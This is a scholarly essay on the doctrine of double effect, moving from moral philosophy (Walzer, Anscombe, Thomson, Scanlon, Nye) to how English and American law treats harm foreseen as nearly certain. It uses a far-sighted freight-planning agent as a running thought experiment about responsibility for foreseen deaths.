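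Under Plan A, the duty to keep side effects small means the planner must check whether another street is empty or whether the lorries could wait ten minutes. This duty grows with foresight, because an agent that can forecast the results of a million routes has far more chances to find a less harmful one.

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the political theorist Michael Walzer added the requirement that soldiers who will harm civilians as a side effect must try to reduce that harm, even at some risk to themselves. He gives the example of Free French airmen who bombed targets in occupied France. They flew low, which put them in greater danger, so that they could bomb more accurately and spare French civilians. Walzer's requirement is a moral one, separate from the law of war's rules on proportionality, and it rules out reading double effect as asking soldiers only to regret the deaths.

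A freight planner has no life to risk, so someone else must bear the burden of protecting the pedestrians. The city could pay for marshals to clear the street, or the hospitals could accept a later delivery. The later delivery is harder to justify, because the burden would then fall on the patients, and Walzer was writing about people who take risks upon themselves.

Moschella thinks it is usually a mistake to apply double effect's proportionality test by weighing benefits against harms, as most writers do, because basic goods have no common measure. She asks instead whether accepting the side effects would break some other moral rule, above all the rule against treating people unfairly. For example, it would be wrong to bomb a tiny munitions factory of no strategic importance in a crowded city. One way to see this is to ask whether the commander would still bomb it if the people living nearby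 were his own country's citizens.

She does allow simple counting when nobody knows anything about the people except how many there are, as with five strangers against one. But the numbers alone are not enough to decide the matter if the one is your eight-year-old daughter, or if the five are escaped murderers. Oddly, this means that a far-sighted agent is allowed to count while its forecasts are vague, but may have to do something more difficult once it can identify the people who will die.

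### Remote harms that are certain

Cataldo (2022), in *The Principle of the Double Effect as Preserving Integral Goodness*, reports five standards that Catholic manuals of moral theology generally used to judge how grave a reason had to be. All five seem reasonable for human beings, who can give most distant harms little weight. It matters a great deal for the freight planner how many of them still justify giving a distant harm less weight when the planner knows it will occur.

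| Standard | The agent needs a graver reason when ... | Does remoteness still reduce the reason needed once the harm is certain? |
|---|---|---|
| Badness of the effect | the harm is worse | No |
| Dependence on the act | the harm depends more heavily on the act | Sometimes |
| Proximity to the act | the harm is closer to the act | Yes, if distance matters in itself |
| Certainty | the harm is more likely | No |
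| Obligation to prevent it | the agent has a stronger duty to prevent the harm | Often |

A harm is no less bad for being far in the future, since a person who dies in 40 years' time loses a life just as a person who dies today does. The biggest reason to give distant harms less weight was uncertainty about whether they would happen, and the better forecast removes that reason entirely.

Proximity is the only standard that refers to distance directly, but it is hard to say why distance should matter. Someone who buries a bomb with a 50-year timer is no less responsible because of the delay. The manuals may have included proximity because distant effects are usually less certain and have more causes. If so, proximity adds nothing for an agent that already knows how likely the harm is and what will cause it.

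The later deaths depend completely on the rerouting in the sense that they would not have happened without it. But the rerouting may have contributed very little to them, because hundreds of other people's decisions come between the lorries and a death decades later. Only this second sense of dependence, the size of the contribution, gives a discount, and many people would accept it where those decisions were free and some of them were reckless.

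The obligation to prevent harm also varies with the relationship between the agent and the victim. A city's freight planner plausibly owes more protection to pedestrians in that city than to strangers in another country in 2060. But the planner would be causing the strangers' deaths, and the duty not to kill strangers does not weaken with distance as obviously as the duty to rescue them does.

So the case for holding an agent less responsible for distant effects rests mainly on dependence and obligation, and both are open to dispute. *Double Think and Double Effect* (1963), an article in the Catholic journal *Blackfriars*, compares a moral act to a stone thrown into a pool, whose ripples "spread out indefinitely". The author thought that weighing the evil against the good was harder than it sounded, even for people who could foresee only the first few effects.

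### Pascal's objection

The best-known satire of double effect is in the seventh of Blaise Pascal's *Provincial Letters* (1656), where a Jesuit explains the method of "directing the intention". The Jesuit says that a gentleman may not fight a duel, but if someone challenges him, he may walk in the appointed field, wait for a man, and defend himself if the man attacks. According to him, a son may also wish for his father's death, so long as he is thinking of the inheritance and feels no hatred.

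If permission depends on what people intend, and they can choose what to have in mind, then anyone clever enough can make almost any act permissible. A terror bomber, for example, could make his bombing permissible just by concentrating on peace.

Anscombe defended double effect, but in "War and Murder" (1961) she complained that Catholics had abused it for centuries. She blamed the mistaken idea that intention is an inner act people can produce at will by "making a little speech" to themselves. In one of her examples, a servant holds the ladder for his burglar master and tells himself that he is only trying to keep his job. He is trying to keep his job, but he is doing so by helping with the burglary, so he intends to help with it whatever he tells himself.

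People's intentions depend on the reasons for which they act, and they can't change those reasons just by concentrating on different ones. Pascal's gentleman brings a sword to the field at the hour named in the challenge, and he would not have gone if his opponent had cancelled. This is good evidence that he went there to fight, even if he told himself otherwise.

People can intend a harm that they regret or leave out of their stated reasons. Finnis and colleagues describe a spy whose house guest finds out about his treason. He is fond of her and pushes her off a cliff with great regret, retching with disgust at himself, but he still intends to kill her. In another of their cases, a company's directors must halt production for a month, and halting in January would save a little money and also stop the workers from forming a union. If the directors choose January to stop the union, they intend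 to stop it, even if the minutes mention only the money. If they would have kept to January even after learning that it would save no money, the saving was not their reason.

This answers the problem of the inner speech, but people can still lie about their reasons. Watt, in *Double Effect Reasoning*, concedes that such hypocrisy is possible, as it is in other kinds of moral reasoning. Observers can still find evidence of it. Cataldo points out that in Aquinas's discussion of self-defence, using more force than necessary is evidence that the defender intended the killing.

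A version of Pascal's complaint still stands. Moschella holds that someone who pushes a heavy man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley does not intend his death, because the plan requires only that his body block the wheels. She still condemns the push as unfair to him. But a critic could reasonably object that this definition of the plan excuses people just as the speech Pascal complained about did, since anyone who describes a plan narrowly enough will never turn out to have intended a death. Chappell (2013), in *What have I done?*, blames the overuse of double effect on the assumption that intention is internal, and would instead use the ordinary shared understanding of an action to determine what counts as doing it. On that view, pushing a man under a trolley very likely counts as killing him. This dispute is part of the closeness problem, and Anscombe's reply to Pascal does not resolve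 it.

### Does proportionality do all the work?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nancy Davis, in "The Doctrine of Double Effect: Problems of Interpretation" (1984), and Alison McIntyre, in "Doing Away with Double Effect" (2001), also object that the proportionality condition is vague, since it requires only a sufficient reason or more good than harm. Once someone works out what would make a particular harm acceptable, that explanation is the whole justification, and saying that the harm was a side effect adds nothing.

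It may be acceptable for a doctor to give a patient a dose of painkiller that will shorten her life if she is close to death, her pain is severe, nothing milder works and she has agreed to it. (This is rare in practice. The encyclopedia cites a broad consensus among specialists that properly used opioids seldom suppress breathing.) Without her agreement, the doctor would act wrongly, even though her death would still be a side effect. Her agreement is not a benefit to weigh against a harm, so even "proportionality" is a poor name for what matters here.

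Defenders have a good answer where the cases match, as they do for the two bombers. Weighing harm against benefit gives the same result for both raids, so if one is worse, something else must explain why. McIntyre could respond that a principle other than double effect explains the difference, or that there is no difference. But either response needs a separate argument, and it gives up the claim that proportionality alone explains our judgments about such cases.

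When the harm is clearly a side effect, the objection is much stronger, and defenders accept a good deal of it. Moschella says that proportionality depends on whether the act breaks any *other* moral rule. James Keenan, a Jesuit moral theologian, makes a related concession in *Taking Aim at the Principle of Double Effect*, a reply to a critic who had called the principle superfluous. He thinks the principle gets its meaning from a particular system of moral thought and would be insignificant without it.

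On this understanding, double effect is enough to rule out Plan B but not to approve Plan A. The further ahead an agent can see, the more of its decisions will resemble the one about Plan A, which depends entirely on the proportionality test, and the closer Davis and McIntyre come to being right about double effect.

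## The view that intention bears on blame and not on permission

Davis and McIntyre's objection leaves double effect with one clear use, ruling out plans like the staged crash. The American philosophers Judith Jarvis Thomson and T. M. Scanlon think double effect can't do that either. They agree that people's intentions matter when others decide whether to blame them, but deny that an otherwise permissible act can be wrong because the agent aims at a harm rather than merely foreseeing it.

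### Thomson's pilot

Thomson (1991), in *Self-Defense*, imagines a pilot whose superiors have ordered him to bomb a town that contains both a munitions factory and a children's hospital. He asks whether he may do it. A believer in double effect apparently has to reply that he may if he would drop the bombs to destroy the factory, but not if he would drop the same bombs to terrorise the enemy by killing the children. Thomson finds this reply very odd, and doubts that anyone can really think the pilot should decide by "looking inward" for the intention he would have.

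Thomson's other case concerns Alfred, who wants his dying wife to die sooner and buys what he thinks is poison but is in fact the only cure for her illness. Thomson says he may surely give it to her, since she needs it to live, although he would be gravely at fault for doing so. A person can be at fault for doing something permissible, and can also do something wrong without being at fault. So fault has no bearing on permissibility, Thomson argues, and neither does intention, which matters morally only because it affects fault.

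Alfred's case proves less than the pilot's because Alfred is mistaken about the facts. Given what he believes, he should not hand over the stuff, and that would be just as true if he merely foresaw her death. A far-sighted agent seldom makes this kind of mistake. The pilot knows exactly what his bombs will do and still has to ask whether he may drop them.

In the first half of Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility*, Scanlon imagines an air force commander asking the prime minister whether a raid is permissible. The raid will destroy a munitions plant and kill some civilians, whose deaths will probably weaken support for the war. It would be absurd for the prime minister to answer that it depends on whether the commander would be aiming at the deaths or only at the plant, because the commander has already described everything the raid will do.

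### Scanlon's diagnosis

If intention has no bearing on whether an act is permissible, we need to explain why so many people think it does. Scanlon (2008), in *Moral Dimensions*, traces the mistake to a confusion between assessing an act and assessing how the agent decided on it. People deciding what to do use a moral principle as a guide to which facts count for or against an act. Critics use the same principle afterwards to check whether someone gave those facts the right weight.

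Suppose a woman breaks a promise to make money. A critic can fairly fault her for treating her own gain as a good enough reason. But if she had asked beforehand why she shouldn't break it, the answer would have been that she had promised, not that she would be aiming at her own gain. The act was wrong because she had promised, and her aim shows what was faulty about her reasoning.

Scanlon explains the two bombers in the same way. On his account, soldiers may use deadly force only when a military objective justifies it and the force is proportionate. Destroying a munitions plant is such an objective but demoralising the public is not, so the terror raid lacks a justification. Critics naturally mention the terror bomber's aim when they describe his error, and this can easily lead them to think that the aim makes the raid wrong. A raid that both destroys the plant and demoralises the country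 is permissible only if destroying the plant would justify it on its own.

The agent's reasons do affect the act's *meaning*, Scanlon's term for the significance, to the agent and to others, of the agent's willingness to act for those reasons. Gibbard, in *Shoulds and Shouldn'ts*, gives the example of a tyrant who spares an innocent man from torture purely for the publicity. The tyrant does what morality requires, but his reasons still reveal an ugly attitude toward the man. Scanlon treats blame as a response to meaning, so people can blame the tyrant without wishing that he had done otherwise.

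The diagnosis works well for the promise but is less convincing for the bombers. It relies on a rule of war under which demoralising civilians does not count as a justification, and a defender of double effect will say that this rule restates their doctrine. Scanlon faces the same difficulty with hospitals. Doctors may give a scarce drug to five patients who each need a fifth of it, and let a sixth patient die who needs all of it, but they may not withhold an available drug from one patient so that his organs will save five others. Scanlon argues that people have a special authority over their own bodies, so other people's need for someone's organs cannot justify an exception to the duty to treat him. Nye objects that Scanlon, in *Moral Dimensions*, merely assumes that this duty exists in the organ case, when there is no such duty to the sixth patient in the drug case.

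Scanlon sketches a more general rule, that the advantages other people would get from someone's being killed or injured cannot justify killing him. He admits that the rule has trouble with one of Thomson's cases, in which a trolley diverted away from five people would loop back and hit them if one man's body did not stop it. Many people would still divert the trolley, although the five survive only because it hits him.

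*Thomas M. Scanlon's Critique of the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Wołk, 2025) discusses Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's test of the diagnosis, which uses another pair of bombers. One pilot bombs civilians solely to end the war and keep the total number of deaths down, ignoring a payment he will receive for the raid. The other bombs a munitions factory solely for the payment and doesn't care about the civilians. If people were confusing bad reasoning with a wrong act, they should be inclined to condemn the second raid and excuse the first. Defenders of double effect do the opposite, though they can see that the second pilot is more callous. Their condemnation of terror bombing therefore probably doesn't come from confusing the two kinds of assessment, though they may still be mistaken about why terror bombing is wrong.

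### Replies that keep intention

Wołk concludes that Scanlon's criticism is valid but applies only to an absolutist version of double effect, which none of the critics he discusses defends. Ralph Wedgwood, for example, defends a moderate version. But the moderate version has the same problem with the pilot. If aiming at the children's deaths merely makes the raid harder to justify, some raids will be justified with one aim and unjustified with the other, and the pilot considering such a raid would still have to examine their own aim.

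Two of Wedgwood's other points are stronger. He complains, as Wołk reports, that Scanlon confuses an agent's intention with the agent's whole motivation, which includes desires, emotions and beliefs. This answers a case that Scanlon takes from Thomson, in which a doctor gives a dying patient a lethal painkiller and relishes the thought of the patient's death. Double effect restricts what the doctor intends, and relishing the thought of a death is not the same as intending it. Wedgwood also points out, according to Nye, that the doctrine forbids doing certain things with certain aims. It does not require people to predict their own intentions and then decide whether to let themselves act. Someone who wonders whether to deceive a friend doesn't have to look inward to find out whether deception is the aim, because the aim is part of what they are thinking of doing.

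The pilot can then sensibly ask what the plan is. Bennett pointed out that a terror bomber has a reason to bomb again if people survive. A prime minister would want to know that before approving the plan. This reply succeeds whenever a difference in aim changes what the agent does or would do, as it does between the two freight plans. It fails in Scanlon's case, where the raid is the same whatever the commander's aim. Moschella reports that the philosopher Uwe Steinhoff compares cases that differ only in the agent's intent and finds no difference in what is permissible.

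Such cases are fairly artificial for human beings, whose plans leave a lot open and whose aims determine how they fill the gaps, but much less so for a far-sighted agent. If a planner has settled every movement in advance and knows what will follow, officials who must approve the plan can learn all its effects from the forecast. Two planners with different aims could submit identical plans.

A further objection to intention-based rules is that nobody can choose their intentions. Nye illustrates it with Gregory Kavka's puzzle, in which a billionaire offers you a million dollars if at midnight you intend to drink a toxin that will make you ill for a day, and to drink it the next morning. You cannot form the intention just to get the money. But Boyle's answer seems sufficient. He points out that people can always obey a rule against intending harm by dropping the plan that requires it, so they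 don't need to be able to form intentions at will. Nye himself thinks the objection misses what is really wrong with such rules.

FitzPatrick (2003), in *Acts, intentions, and moral permissibility*, replies to Thomson by distinguishing types of act from tokens, the particular acts that individual agents perform. On one use of this distinction, a raid is permissible if someone could carry out a raid of that type for a good enough end without using the deaths as a means. The pilot then doesn't need to examine his own intentions, and a malicious pilot may fly the same mission as a decent one. But this makes the actual pilot's intention irrelevant to whether the raid is permissible, which is most of what Thomson wanted to show.

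### A right not to be used

Nelkin and Rickless (2014), in *Three Cheers for Double Effect*, look for the reason against intended harm in the victims' rights. They build on Quinn (1989), who distinguishes two kinds of harmful agency in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*. In *direct* agency, the agent harms the victims by deliberately involving them in something because their involvement serves the agent's purpose. In *indirect* agency, the agent either intends no such involvement or intends one that does not contribute to the harm. Nelkin and Rickless hold that when someone must suffer a foreseen harm for the sake of a good, and no lesser harm would do, direct agency needs a stronger justification than indirect agency, other things being equal.

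Quinn justifies the distinction by arguing that direct agency involves an offensive presumption that the victim is available for the agent's purposes. Nelkin and Rickless call this a "dependent right" rationale and defend an "independent right" rationale instead. Both are in the Kantian tradition. On a rights-based rationale, the children in the hospital have a claim against anyone who would use them, and the pilot can respect that claim by thinking about them rather than about himself.

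It is less clear that this claim is stronger than other victims' claims. Thomson imagines a track worker with a subway train coming towards him. In one case, he can save himself by pulling another worker out of a small alcove into the train's path. In a second, he can force his way into the alcove and crush the other worker. In a third, there is no alcove, and he can shove the other worker in front of the train to stop it. He needs the person he kills only in the third. Thomson thinks all three are equally bad, and that someone who crushes a man as if he weren't there shows him no more respect than someone who uses him. Anyone who agrees with her about these cases will doubt that the crash victims in Plan B have a complaint that the pedestrians in Plan A lack.

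Reibetanz (1998), in *A problem for the doctrine of double effect*, finds another difficulty in Quinn's rationale. If certain reasons for acting are what make intended harm wrong, any act done for those reasons must be wrong too, including some that double effect is supposed to allow. A pilot might bomb the factory in the belief that enemy civilians are his to do with as he likes. His attitude is as offensive as the terror bomber's, but it seems odd to call off a justified raid because of it. Nelkin and Rickless might avoid this problem by tying the right to what happens to the victims rather than to the agent's attitude towards them. However, the right in their version is still defined partly by what the agent deliberately does to further a purpose.

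### Nye's objective version

Nye accepts Thomson's and Scanlon's conclusion that intention does not affect whether an act is permissible, but he still tries to defend double effect. To illustrate their conclusion, he imagines that you can save either five drowning swimmers or your rival, who is also drowning, and that you are going to save the five. A group of mind-readers called the Impurity Police will rescue a child if, and only if, you let your rival drown partly with the intention that he die. You can choose your intentions, and your rival drowns either way. Nye thinks it would be monstrous to refuse to form that intention, because you would have to tell the child's parents that you cared more about the purity of your heart than about saving their child.

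On Nye's own version, if an act or omission benefits some people at the expense of others, those benefits count for much less in its favour, whatever anyone intended. In one of his examples, you have been buying a processed food, although cheaper food was available, and then learn that its makers kill children to produce it. On the intention-based version, your purchases were not specially objectionable until you found out. Nye thinks they were specially objectionable all along, and that you should be glad to find out so that you can stop.

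Nye does not count the link between harm and benefit as a reason against acting. If it were one, you would be allowed to save two swimmers and let a third drown, but not if you learned that the third's organs would also save three hospital patients. The rescue would become wrong because it did some extra good. On Nye's version, you may still save the two, and the benefit to the three patients adds little to the case for saving them.

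This gives the pilot an answer and rules out Plan B without asking about the planner's state of mind. The patients would live only because two people die to clear the road, so saving them counts for little against the two deaths, which count in full. Thomson had considered a reading based on "sheer causal order" and thought it obviously hopeless. She describes a raid that hits both a factory and a hospital, after which the enemy surrenders because of the children, not the lost munitions. It is hard to believe that this makes the raid impermissible. Nye can say that the pilot acted blamelessly on his evidence. But a far-sighted pilot would have known how the victory would come about, and Nye would then have to say that the benefit hardly counted.

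His version also loses some of the verdicts that made double effect attractive. He is sceptical that tactical bombing is much easier to justify than terror bombing, and he thinks that driving over one trapped person to reach five who are drowning is about as abhorrent as pushing a man in front of a trolley. That makes even Plan A doubtful. Like Nelkin and Rickless, he also needs a solution to the closeness problem.

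Better forecasts would make his version laborious to apply, since the planner would have to check how each benefit comes about. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 later rescues under Plan A happen only because other people die, for instance by donating a kidney at death. If those 300 count for a tenth as much, the benefits of Plan A are worth 740 lives (10 + 700 + 30). That is fewer than the 1,002 deaths, but Nye's discount applies to omissions too. If the lorries stay on their old routes, 1,002 people survive, and if 300 of them also owe their lives to someone else's death, the benefits of staying are worth 732 lives. The planner still has a reason to go, because the difference is 8 lives, as before. Someone who thinks killing is worse than letting die could not simply compare the two totals.

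### Where a limit could come from

If intention does not bear on permission, the fact that the planner aimed at none of the 1,002 deaths under Plan A does not exempt it from justifying any of them. Any limit on what it must justify has to come from which deaths the rules about killing cover and which benefits can justify an exception.

Thomson's own explanation relies on rights. She argues that a bystander, someone who plays no part in causing another person's danger, keeps the right not to be killed even if killing the bystander is the only way to save that person. She defends this only for one life against one, so a planner cannot use it to weigh two lives against ten. It also makes the problem of foresight worse if the right covers distant deaths, because the 1,000 people who die in later decades are bystanders too.

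Scanlon's *contractualism* is more helpful. On this view, valid moral principles are the ones nobody could reasonably reject as guides to conduct. People could reasonably reject a principle that let others break promises whenever they liked, because it would defeat the point of promising, but they could also reject one that made them keep every promise, however great the burden. A ban on causing any foreseen death, however remote, looks too strict in the same way. It would stop a far-sighted planner from sending supplies anywhere, and patients who needed them could reasonably object.

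But a woman who will die in 2060 because of the rerouting has as much at stake as the patients do. She can ask why her death should count for nothing when the planner knows about it. The best reply is probably that someone else would die if the lorries stayed where they were. That reply depends on the later deaths and rescues roughly balancing, not on what the planner intends, and it does not establish how much weight her death should have when they don't balance.

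This limit is also much less definite than Boyle's. Scanlon thinks we often can't state a principle fully enough for people to apply it without judgment, even to clear cases. A city could not simply write such a principle into the planner's instructions.

Intention could still limit blame. Suppose officials in one city approve Plan A after giving every foreseen death its due weight. Officials in another city approve an identical plan because the two pedestrians it would kill are journalists who have been investigating them. The same number of people die for the same benefits, so on Scanlon's view the plans are either both permissible or both impermissible, but the second city's officials deserve far more blame.

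Even for blame, the distinction between intended and foreseen harm may be the wrong one. Scanlon repeats Bennett's doubt that we learn much about a person from whether they adopt a harm as a means or merely put up with it. The officials who want the journalists dead have a bad ultimate goal. Lippert-Rasmussen's selfish pilot intends nobody's death but still seems to deserve a good deal of blame, because he gives the civilians no thought. Officials who knew about all 1,002 deaths and ignored them would seem to deserve blame for the same reason.

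Blame in Scanlon's sense also involves changing one's relationship with the person blamed, for example by ceasing to trust them. The victims' families can change their relationship with the officials in this way, but it is harder to say what relationship the families had with the planner.

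## How the law treats harm foreseen as nearly certain

Scanlon can leave people to apply his principles with judgment, but a judge has to give a jury a rule. Lawyers have therefore had to decide whether to treat foreseeing a death as nearly certain the same as aiming at it, and their answer varies by area of law. The law of murder mostly treats the two as equivalent. When an injured person sues for damages, much depends on whether the defendant could tell who would be hurt. The law of war has different rules for aiming at civilian deaths and merely expecting them.

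### The bomb on the aircraft

A man insures a parcel, hides a time bomb in it and sends it by air. He wants the insurance money, and to get it he needs the parcel destroyed but not the passengers killed. But he knows that the bomb will go off over the sea and almost certainly kill them, so lawyers, borrowing Bentham's term, say that he *obliquely* intends their deaths.

Hardly anyone doubts that a man who knowingly kills a planeload of people for an insurance payout is a murderer. The doctrine of double effect also condemns him, because the payout is nowhere near a grave enough reason for killing them, so the example doesn't refute the doctrine. It is a problem only for a legal definition of murder that requires the killer to aim at death or injury.

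American lawyers often deal with harm foreseen as nearly certain by recognising a second mental state besides intention. The *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute adopted in 1962 and many states have drawn on, defines four mental states. People cause a result *purposely* if causing it is their "conscious object", and *knowingly* if they are aware that it is "practically certain" to follow. They act *recklessly* if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and *negligently* if they fail to notice such a risk when they should have. The man with the parcel destroys it purposely and kills the passengers knowingly. Either state of mind is enough for murder under the Code.

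So the Code distinguishes intended from foreseen death but treats them alike in defining murder. The distinction matters more elsewhere. For example, an accomplice to a crime must generally have the purpose of promoting it, so a shopkeeper who sells petrol to a man he knows to be an arsonist, but cares only about the sale, may not be an accomplice.

Purpose doesn't require any particular level of foresight. An assassin who fires from a mile away and expects to miss still acts purposely. If an offence requires knowledge, proof of purpose is also enough, but the reverse isn't true.

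### Virtual certainty in English law

English judges reached a similar result by broadening the meaning of intention. In *Regina v. Woollin* (1998), a father had lost his temper and thrown his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, fracturing the baby's skull and killing him. The prosecution accepted that he had not wanted to kill or seriously injure the child. Murder in England requires an intention to do one or the other, and the trial judge had told the jury they could find that intention if the father realised there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, held that this instruction blurred the distinction between intention and recklessness, and replaced the murder conviction with one for manslaughter.

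The correct jury direction came from *Nedrick*, a 1986 case in which a man poured paraffin through the front door of a house and set it alight, killing a child. Jurors may not find intention unless they are sure that death or serious injury was a virtual certainty, barring some unforeseen intervention, and that the defendant realised this.

Judges had struggled for decades over the level of foresight required. In 1960 the Lords restored a murder conviction that a lower court had reduced to manslaughter. They held that it was enough that death or serious injury was a "likely" result, and that the defendant could be presumed to have foreseen what a reasonable person would have. Parliament reversed the second of these holdings in 1967. In *Hyam* (1974), a woman had burned down her rival's house and killed the rival's children. One judge in the majority required foresight that serious harm was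 highly probable, another that it was probable, and the third that there was a serious risk of it. Lord Steyn, who gave the main speech in *Woollin*, thought virtual certainty was the right level and that juries could understand it.

His speech leaves unclear whether foreseeing a result as virtually certain is the same as intending it or only evidence of intention. He says the effect of the direction is that "a result foreseen as virtually certain is an intended result". But he also wanted judges to tell jurors that they may "find" intention from such foresight, in place of the older word "infer". Jurors would have nothing left to find if the foresight were itself intention, but if it is only evidence, they could believe that the man with the parcel foresaw every death and still acquit him of murder.

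Lawyers disagreed about this before and after the judgment. *Woollin*, a commentary on the case, reports that its writer had understood an earlier decision, *Moloney*, to treat foresight only as evidence of intention. But even Lord Bridge, who gave the leading speech in *Moloney*, made an exception for results that a person foresees as a "moral certainty". He imagined a man who boards a plane for Manchester to escape his pursuers, although Manchester is the last place he wants to be. Lord Bridge thought the man plainly intended to go there. Catching that flight is how the man escapes, however, so many people will feel that he intends to go to Manchester even in the narrow sense. The example therefore differs from the bombed aircraft, where killing the passengers is not a means to the bomber's end.

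In *R v Matthews and Alleyne* (2003), the defendants threw a young man off a bridge into a river after he had told them he could not swim. The Court of Appeal preferred to treat the *Woollin* direction as a rule of evidence rather than of substantive law, but saw very little difference between the two. A jury that is sure the defendants knew he would drown is very unlikely to find that they did not intend his death.

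### Where justification takes over

If near certainty counts as intention, judges need another way to acquit people who were right to accept a death. The Court of Appeal faced that problem in *Re A* (2000), a case about newborn conjoined twins known as Jodie and Mary. Mary's heart and lungs could not keep her alive, so she depended on Jodie's circulation. Without surgery, both would die within months. Surgeons could probably save Jodie by separating them, but Mary would die within minutes.

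Two of the three judges, Lord Justices Ward and Brooke, accepted that under *Woollin* the surgeons would intend Mary's death, although they did not want it. Lord Justice Robert Walker disagreed, because the surgeons' purpose was to help. All three allowed the operation. Brooke relied on necessity, the defence that an act was needed to avoid a greater evil, and Ward relied on an argument close to self-defence on Jodie's behalf. A supporter of double effect would say that Walker described the surgeons' state of mind correctly, but his colleagues reached the same result without narrowing the legal meaning of intention.

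English criminal law treats the freight planner's Plan A more harshly than double effect does. Officials who send the lorries down a street knowing that two pedestrians will almost certainly die have the state of mind for murder. They can't defend themselves by saying the deaths were only a side effect. They would have to rely on necessity, and apart from a narrow exception in *Re A*, English judges have refused that defence to murder since the nineteenth-century case of two shipwrecked sailors who killed and ate a cabin boy.

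The Model Penal Code has a broader defence for people who choose the lesser of two evils. Its drafters' commentary gives the example of breaching a dyke to save a town, knowing that the water will flood a farm. The defence compares the harm caused with the harm avoided, and it can apply even when someone's death is not a side effect. On its face it could therefore excuse the staged crash in Plan B as readily as Plan A.

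Better forecasts can also change the offence a person commits. Lord Steyn discusses a terrorist whose bomb kills a member of the bomb disposal team. He accepts that this may not be murder under the virtual certainty test, because the terrorist may not have foreseen the death as virtually certain. He was not much troubled by this, since manslaughter can carry a life sentence. A terrorist who planted the same bomb with a reliable forecast that the officer would die would meet the test. If a planner could foresee most of the results of its actions with near certainty, many killings that the law now treats as reckless would be murder.

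The 1,000 later deaths in the planner's case also raise a problem of causation. English courts usually hold that a stranger's free and informed decision breaks the chain between a defendant's act and a later death, so the planner would not have legally caused many of these deaths. The Model Penal Code's section on causation, by contrast, lets a court treat a result as too remote mainly when it differs from what the defendant had in mind. A planner that predicted each death exactly could not claim such a difference. The drafters were surely not thinking of a defendant that could see several decades ahead, and it would be odd if the planner's accuracy alone made it a mass murderer, but the wording gives a court little reason to cut off liability at any particular date.

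### Dying patients in New York

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Vacco v. Quill* (1997) is the best-known American decision to rely on the difference between intending and foreseeing a death. Three doctors and three gravely ill patients challenged New York's ban on assisting suicide. They argued that the state treated like cases differently, because it let patients refuse life support but forbade doctors to prescribe lethal drugs. A federal appeals court agreed, reasoning that ending life support was "nothing more nor less than assisted suicide".

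The Supreme Court reversed that decision on two grounds, causation and intent. A patient who refuses life support dies of the underlying disease, while one who swallows a lethal prescription dies of the drug. A doctor who withdraws treatment may intend only to respect the patient's wishes, and a doctor who gives strong painkillers may intend only to relieve pain, even if the drugs hasten death. But a doctor who helps with a suicide necessarily intends the patient to die.

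Chief Justice Rehnquist, writing for the court, contrasted acting "because of" an end with acting "in spite of" an unintended but foreseen consequence. He quoted a lower-court judge's example of General Eisenhower, who sent soldiers onto the beaches of Normandy to liberate Europe, knowing that many would die. A footnote discussed terminal sedation, in which doctors keep a dying patient unconscious, often without artificial food and water. The challengers had described this as inducing a coma and then starving the person to death. Rehnquist replied that a state may permit palliative care that has the "foreseen but unintended 'double effect'" of hastening death.

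The ruling endorses the doctrine less strongly than it first appears to. The court was deciding whether New York was allowed to distinguish the two practices, not whether intention makes a moral difference, and a state needs only a rational basis for a law of this kind. The causation argument also has little to do with intention. It is closer to the distinction between doing and allowing harm, and it would support the ban on assisted suicide even if every doctor who withdrew life support hoped the patient would die.

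The painkiller cases are a harder test of the court's reasoning because the doctor's drug may cause the death. The court wrote that such drugs "may hasten" death, which describes a risk. If a doctor were practically certain that a dose would kill, the Model Penal Code would class the killing as knowing, even if the aim was to relieve pain. The doctor would have to justify the dose on other grounds, such as the patient's consent and the lack of any milder treatment. McIntyre (2004), in *The Double Life of Double Effect*, criticises the court for assuming that double effect explains why ordinary palliative care and terminal sedation are permissible. She takes the traditional doctrine to be a ban on using harm as a means, and distinguishes it from other arguments that start from the claim that nobody intended the result.

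Rehnquist also conceded that doctors' actual intentions may not always differ between the two practices. "In the absence of omniscience", he wrote, the state could act on the reasonableness of the distinction. The state lacks knowledge of what doctors and patients intend, and even a perfect forecast of when each patient would die would not provide it.

Eisenhower knew that many soldiers would die but not which ones, while a doctor with a syringe knows whose death is in question. The court did not discuss this difference between the two cases.

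### The builder who knows that workers will die

This difference matters a great deal in tort law, under which people sue for injuries. A claim for battery requires intent. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of American case law that judges often follow, counts a consequence as intended if someone acts with the purpose of producing it or "knowing that the consequence is substantially certain to result".

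In *Garratt v. Dailey* (1955), five-year-old Brian Dailey moved a garden chair as Ruth Garratt was about to sit down, and she fell and broke her hip. The Washington Supreme Court held that he had committed battery if he knew with substantial certainty that she would try to sit where the chair had been, even if he did not want to hurt her. The trial judge then found that he had known, and Garratt won $11,000.

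Taken literally, the rule would treat everyone who runs a large and dangerous business as an intentional wrongdoer. In one *Restatement* example, a landowner who commissions a high-rise building can confidently predict that the work will seriously injure some of the builders. A railway company and a knife manufacturer can make similar predictions. According to the *Restatement*, none of them intends the injuries. This classification matters because intentional wrongdoers are more likely to owe punitive damages, and their liability insurance often won't pay. In many states, an employee can also sue an employer for an intentional injury but must otherwise accept a fixed workers' compensation payment.

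The *Restatement* limits the rule to defendants who know that they will harm a particular victim, or "someone within a small class of potential victims within a localized area", so that it does not cover the builder. The test becomes less persuasive as the victims become harder to identify, the time frame longer and the chain of causes more complicated. In *Shaw v. Brown & Williamson* (1997), a lorry driver who had developed lung cancer after years of sharing a cab with a smoker sued a tobacco company. The federal court in Maryland rejected the battery claim. The company may have known that smoke from its cigarettes would reach some non-smokers, but that general knowledge was not enough.

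Kenneth Simons defends the limit, with qualifications, in "Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed" (2012). He contrasts the *individualised* knowledge of a motorist who drives on knowing he will hit the pedestrian in front of him with the *statistical* knowledge of a builder who knows that a large project will injure somebody. One difficulty he explores is that people can acquire statistical knowledge just by doing more of something acceptable on a small scale.

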